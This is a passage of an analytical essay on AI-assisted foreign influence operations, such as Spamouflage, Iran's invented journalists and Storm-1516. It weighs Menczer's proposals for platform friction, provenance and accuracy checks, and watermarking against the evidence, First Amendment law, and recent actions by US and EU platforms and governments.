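The research company Graphika also found accounts on X, probably linked to China, that posed as American voters and questioned the integrity of the elections. They belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) quotes Linvill as seeing "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", because the network is so bad at imitating Americans. One flagged account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it, but either would be a way to get an audience without persuasive AI.

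An Iranian operation offers better evidence that AI personas can be believable. OpenAI reported in October that the operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. According to Linvill, legitimate outlets published some of the work (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Editors at those outlets presumably look harder at a stranger's writing than most social media users do.

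None of these cases is a swarm of adaptive agents building a false consensus. Such swarms may have gone unnoticed, and the United States has dismantled much of its infrastructure for tracking influence campaigns, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, according to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026). X, acting on its own, suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, as *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reported in mid-October. But that number doesn't show how many people the accounts reached or how much AI they used.

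### Measuring a real campaign

In a December 2026 interview, Linvill and a Clemson colleague, Patrick Warren, discussed a new study that measures how a real campaign affected what people talk about (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). The study follows 11 stories that Storm-1516 invented about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and luxuries such as a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry.

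Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, and it is hard to repeat the story without the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore measure what share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained the telltale word, and compare that share before and after each release. On average, the invented story made up about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the following week.

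Such a count includes people who mock or debunk the story. The 11 stories were also well documented, and stories that failed completely are less likely to be documented, so 8% may be higher than the campaign's usual result. Even so, 8% is a large share of the conversation about a head of state, and it comes from real posts instead of a simulation.

The result supports a central point of Menczer's, that an influence operation can do harm by crowding a public conversation without changing anyone's mind. It gives much less support to his account of the method. Storm-1516 used AI to swap faces in its videos, but it spread its stories mainly through influencers who already had the trust of a suitable audience. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026), hacked files confirm that a Russian think tank with government ties financed John Mark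 Dougan, an American in Russia whom reporters consider the campaign's architect. SimSoM has no equivalent of a paid influencer, so its fake accounts have to win their own followers, whereas Storm-1516 could pay for access to an existing audience.

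## What did Menczer ask platforms and governments to do, and what are the objections?

In October 2024, Menczer asked platforms to make fake accounts harder to run, and suggested that they require proof of accuracy or provenance before a post reaches a large audience. He has not specified how the second, more ambitious idea would work, and it faces serious practical and legal problems. Since then, the European Union has adopted rules close to some of his requests, while US platforms and the federal government have mostly moved in the opposite direction.

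### The October 2024 proposals

Stricter sign-up requirements would make each fake account more expensive to create, which matters more now that generating text costs almost nothing. They would be less effective against old accounts that an operator buys or hijacks, as the fox8 operator may have done.

Menczer also wants platforms to make automated posting harder, and to challenge accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human. That would hinder flooding, but a botnet that posts slowly, such as the pro-Trump one Clemson researchers found, would never trigger the challenge.

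His next proposal is friction, meaning anything that slows people down before they share, such as a prompt or a short quiz. He wants platforms to combine it with education, which his own research supports. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, added two settings to the SimSoM simulation. One is the probability that a prompt stops a user about to reshare something. The other is the probability that a user who has seen a prompt learns from it and then chooses posts by quality instead of appeal.

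Friction alone reduced the number of posts without raising their average quality, because the prompt stopped both good and bad posts. When the prompt stopped 10% of reshares and everyone learned from it, average quality rose by more than a third, to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When learning was half as likely, average quality reached 0.41. More friction didn't help further, because it also stopped people who had learned to choose well.

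These gains depend on the assumption that a quiz can teach people to choose what to share based on its quality. The model also doesn't distinguish fake accounts from real ones, so it can't show whether friction would hold back an influence operation. Jahn and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose a field experiment with quizzes about a platform's community standards.

Menczer's own work complicates his request that platforms teach users about deceptive AI content. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell bot-like profiles from real ones, without telling them whether their answers were right. Participants' average estimate of the share of social media accounts that are bots rose from 31.9% before the task to 37.8% after it. They also became less confident that they could spot a bot,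 and the share who favored the strictest regulations rose from 27.1% to 38.6%.

The experiment had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the change. A lesson that told people which answers were right might also work better. But a campaign that only warns people about bots could encourage them to dismiss real opponents as fake. The result is also a problem for Menczer because some public support for rules like his may come from alarm rather than a sound estimate of the threat.

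### Why regulate distribution?

Menczer argues that regulation should target the spread of AI content on platforms rather than its generation, because open models let operators build their own tools. A rule for OpenAI doesn't bind someone who runs a modified model privately, but a platform can limit a post's reach no matter what software produced it.

Some skeptics' reasoning supports this focus on distribution. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI lowers propagandists' costs but gives them no new capabilities. If so, an operation can still fail for lack of an audience, and it makes sense to intervene in distribution. But Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part IV* suggests that holding AI developers or deployers liable may address some harms better than regulating platforms further. Liability could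 work against a company that sells a voice-cloning service, but it would do little about an anonymous operator abroad.

The idea of checking content before it spreads goes back at least to Menczer's 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with David Crandall, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Apu Kapadia. The Observatory on Social Media's fox8 preprint cites that article for the suggestion that platforms might have to require accounts to prove that content is "organic" before many people see it. By October 2024, the proposal was to check accuracy or provenance instead. In an abstract for his 2025 talk, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Center published, Menczer extended the idea to search engines and called for research into ways of challenging provenance.

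These tests would flag different content. A lie typed by a paid employee is organic in the sense that a person wrote it, and a correct summary written by ChatGPT is accurate but not organic.

### One post through the check

Suppose an account posts a video of a worker shredding ballots, with a caption that names an Ohio county and says the ballots were valid votes. The platform lets the post spread normally until it has 10,000 views, then stops recommending it and asks the creator for proof. The video and the threshold are invented. Menczer says only that the check should come before "a large number of people" see the content.

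The creator might send a file with a signed record of when it was filmed and on what device. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which includes hardware makers, publishers and platforms, has proposed a technical standard for such records. The record could help show that the footage is genuine, but not that the ballots were valid votes rather than test sheets. Since Menczer asks for accuracy *or* provenance, the post could pass even if its caption were false. The Royal Society's *Digital content provenance workshop note* calls provenance an "imperfect and limited" but still critically important response to AI misinformation.

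The origin of a written post is harder to document. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), authenticating text widely would require radical changes to internet protocols.

If the platform required accuracy, somebody would have to judge it, and Menczer doesn't say who. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes how hard this is. She built an AI tool that drafts corrections for Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate notes on posts. State and local government websites often blocked the tool. On Election Day, officials are too busy running the vote to answer every viral video, and she notes that rumors sometimes turn out to be true. A platform that waited for confirmation would delay accurate eyewitness reports along with false ones.

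Crowd judgment can also fail, because X publishes a Community Note only if raters with differing perspectives agree on it. When influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claim, but no note passed the rating process.

Anonymous speakers would also risk being identified. A county employee who filmed the shredding might lose their job if the proof revealed their name, device or location. A platform could accept proof that omits the name, but an operator could more easily supply such proof too.

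A botnet like fox8, whose accounts each had few followers, could also avoid the check by spreading one message to thousands of people without any single post reaching the threshold. To prevent this, a platform would have to recognize the same message in different words across many accounts, so it would again face the problem of detecting coordination.

The proposal seems much more effective against Storm-1516's videos about James Talarico. A 10,000-view threshold would have caught the widely seen one early, and its makers would have struggled to show where the footage came from.

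### Could AI judge accuracy?

A platform with millions of posts a day would probably need AI for much of this checking. Menczer and three colleagues tested how people respond to AI fact-checks in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), later published in *PNAS*. They showed 2,159 US participants 40 real political headlines. Half were true, and half favored each party.

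Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave these verdicts:

| Headlines | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
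| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, which for belief is

discernment = % of true headlines believed − % of false headlines believed

Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts lowered average discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by about 18 points. The verdicts were clearly harmful only for some headlines. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. But people became 11.09 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had correctly confirmed.

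The paper's title is accurate for certain errors, but the experiment does not show that AI fact-checks make people worse at judging news overall. The comparison with human fact-checks is also imperfect. DeVerna and colleagues collected answers from the human fact-check group about a year later. The human fact-checks also opened with a plain verdict and described the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT's were often vague.

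The table shows what would have happened if a platform had used these verdicts to decide which posts could spread. If it had released only the headlines that ChatGPT called true, it would have blocked all 20 false ones, but also 17 of the 20 true ones. If it had also released the "unsure" headlines, it would have let through 16 true and 2 false.

Current models that can search the web would probably do much better. But DeVerna and colleagues describe a "breaking news problem", in which a model has to judge events it has never encountered. Search helps only once someone has published reliable information, and DiResta's tool had the same problem in 2026.

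### Free speech

Menczer argues that these measures would protect free speech. "The right of free speech is not a right of exposure," he writes, and he counts flooding as a form of censorship. This is a good argument against letting one operator pose as a thousand people, but a weaker defense of an accuracy check, which would also restrict real people who speak for themselves. On a platform where most people see what an algorithm recommends, a speaker without exposure has little chance of being heard. Whoever decides which claims have enough proof would have great power over political debate, even if they never deleted a post.

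US law treats a platform's own choice very differently from a government order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment generally protects platforms' decisions about what to show in their main feeds. X or Facebook could therefore adopt Menczer's check voluntarily. A law that required it would face several obstacles:

- In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court rejected the idea that false statements lose protection merely because they are false.
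- In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected anonymous political leaflets.
- In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

*Lamont* is especially relevant because the government had only added a step before delivery, not banned the material. A foreign government may have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive what it sends. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that regulating bots raises First Amendment issues. Menczer's limits on posting rates would probably be easier to defend in court than his accuracy test, since they apply regardless of a post's content.

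California tried to regulate deceptive election content directly. One 2024 law restricted who could distribute it, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk shared, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the first law on 2 October 2024, six days before Menczer's essay appeared. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, the first on First Amendment grounds and the second because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that largely shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Menczer's approach could face the same Section 230 problem, since the platform law also regulated distribution. X has also sued to overturn Minnesota's election deepfake law.

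### The 2026 list

In his February 2026 essay, Menczer recommends different measures. He wants regulation that gives researchers access to platform data, and he wants platforms to look for coordinated behavior. He also asks AI companies and platforms to watermark and label AI content, and calls for limits on making money from inauthentic engagement. He does not include his most distinctive earlier proposal, the check before wide exposure.

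Access to data rightly comes first, because outsiders can't study coordination without it. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines AI-text scores for single messages with patterns across users, topics and time. The method recovered campaigns planted for the study. It also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US election, though in real data nobody can be sure which flagged messages were genuine.

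Watermarking fits awkwardly with Menczer's 2024 position. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system adds as it generates content, so it depends on the AI developer, whom he had said regulation should not target. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because he now asks companies to adopt watermarking standards and does not say that the law should require them. Watermarks could catch careless operators who use commercial models. But the fox8 preprint notes that operators could remove watermarks from open models, the same models that led him to focus on distribution, and a missing watermark would not show that a person wrote a post.

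Labels can also change what a post means. *Moderating Synthetic Content* gives the example of a fake recording of a politician, which listeners may take as satire once its creator labels it as AI-made. The label would then reduce the harm without anyone removing the recording. A label would do little about a fake account whose individual posts are true.

Cutting off payments would help most against operators who want money, as fox8's apparently did, and less against campaigns with government funding. Platforms could do much more, since *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) finds that few stop creators from earning money from AI-generated content. According to UChicago Computer Science, 27 of the 40 platforms in that study explicitly address AI-generated content in their policies.

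### What platforms and governments have done

Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. In January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking program, which it replaced with a system like X's Community Notes. X lets AI write Community Notes, but it charges for the data access that DiResta says her tool would need to read posts there.

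X has still acted against some fake accounts. Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center*, reported in August that the company had found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts, about 200 of which allegedly focused on opposing AI data centers. Since November 2025, X has also let users see the country an account operates from. Fowler (2026), in *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot*, mentions that X listed MAGA Nation, an account with nearly 400,000 followers, in Eastern Europe. The country label is a simple form of provenance that doesn't require judging whether posts are true. However, it doesn't reveal who runs an account, and an operator can disguise a location.

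The European Union has done the most to meet Menczer's request for data. Since October 2025, its Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers who study risks to the EU to apply for large platforms' internal data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

The EU's AI Act also requires AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, though the Commission later proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add the marks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) judged that the tools available at the time could not meet the law's expectations for detecting AI-generated media.

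In the United States, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Two months later, the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, and the National Science Foundation began canceling grants for research on misinformation. Officials defended the closures by citing censorship. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department office of silencing Americans, and the foundation said it would not fund work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' right to speak. The Observatory on Social Media's latest annual report describes growing barriers to data, difficulty getting funding, and researchers being targeted for their work.
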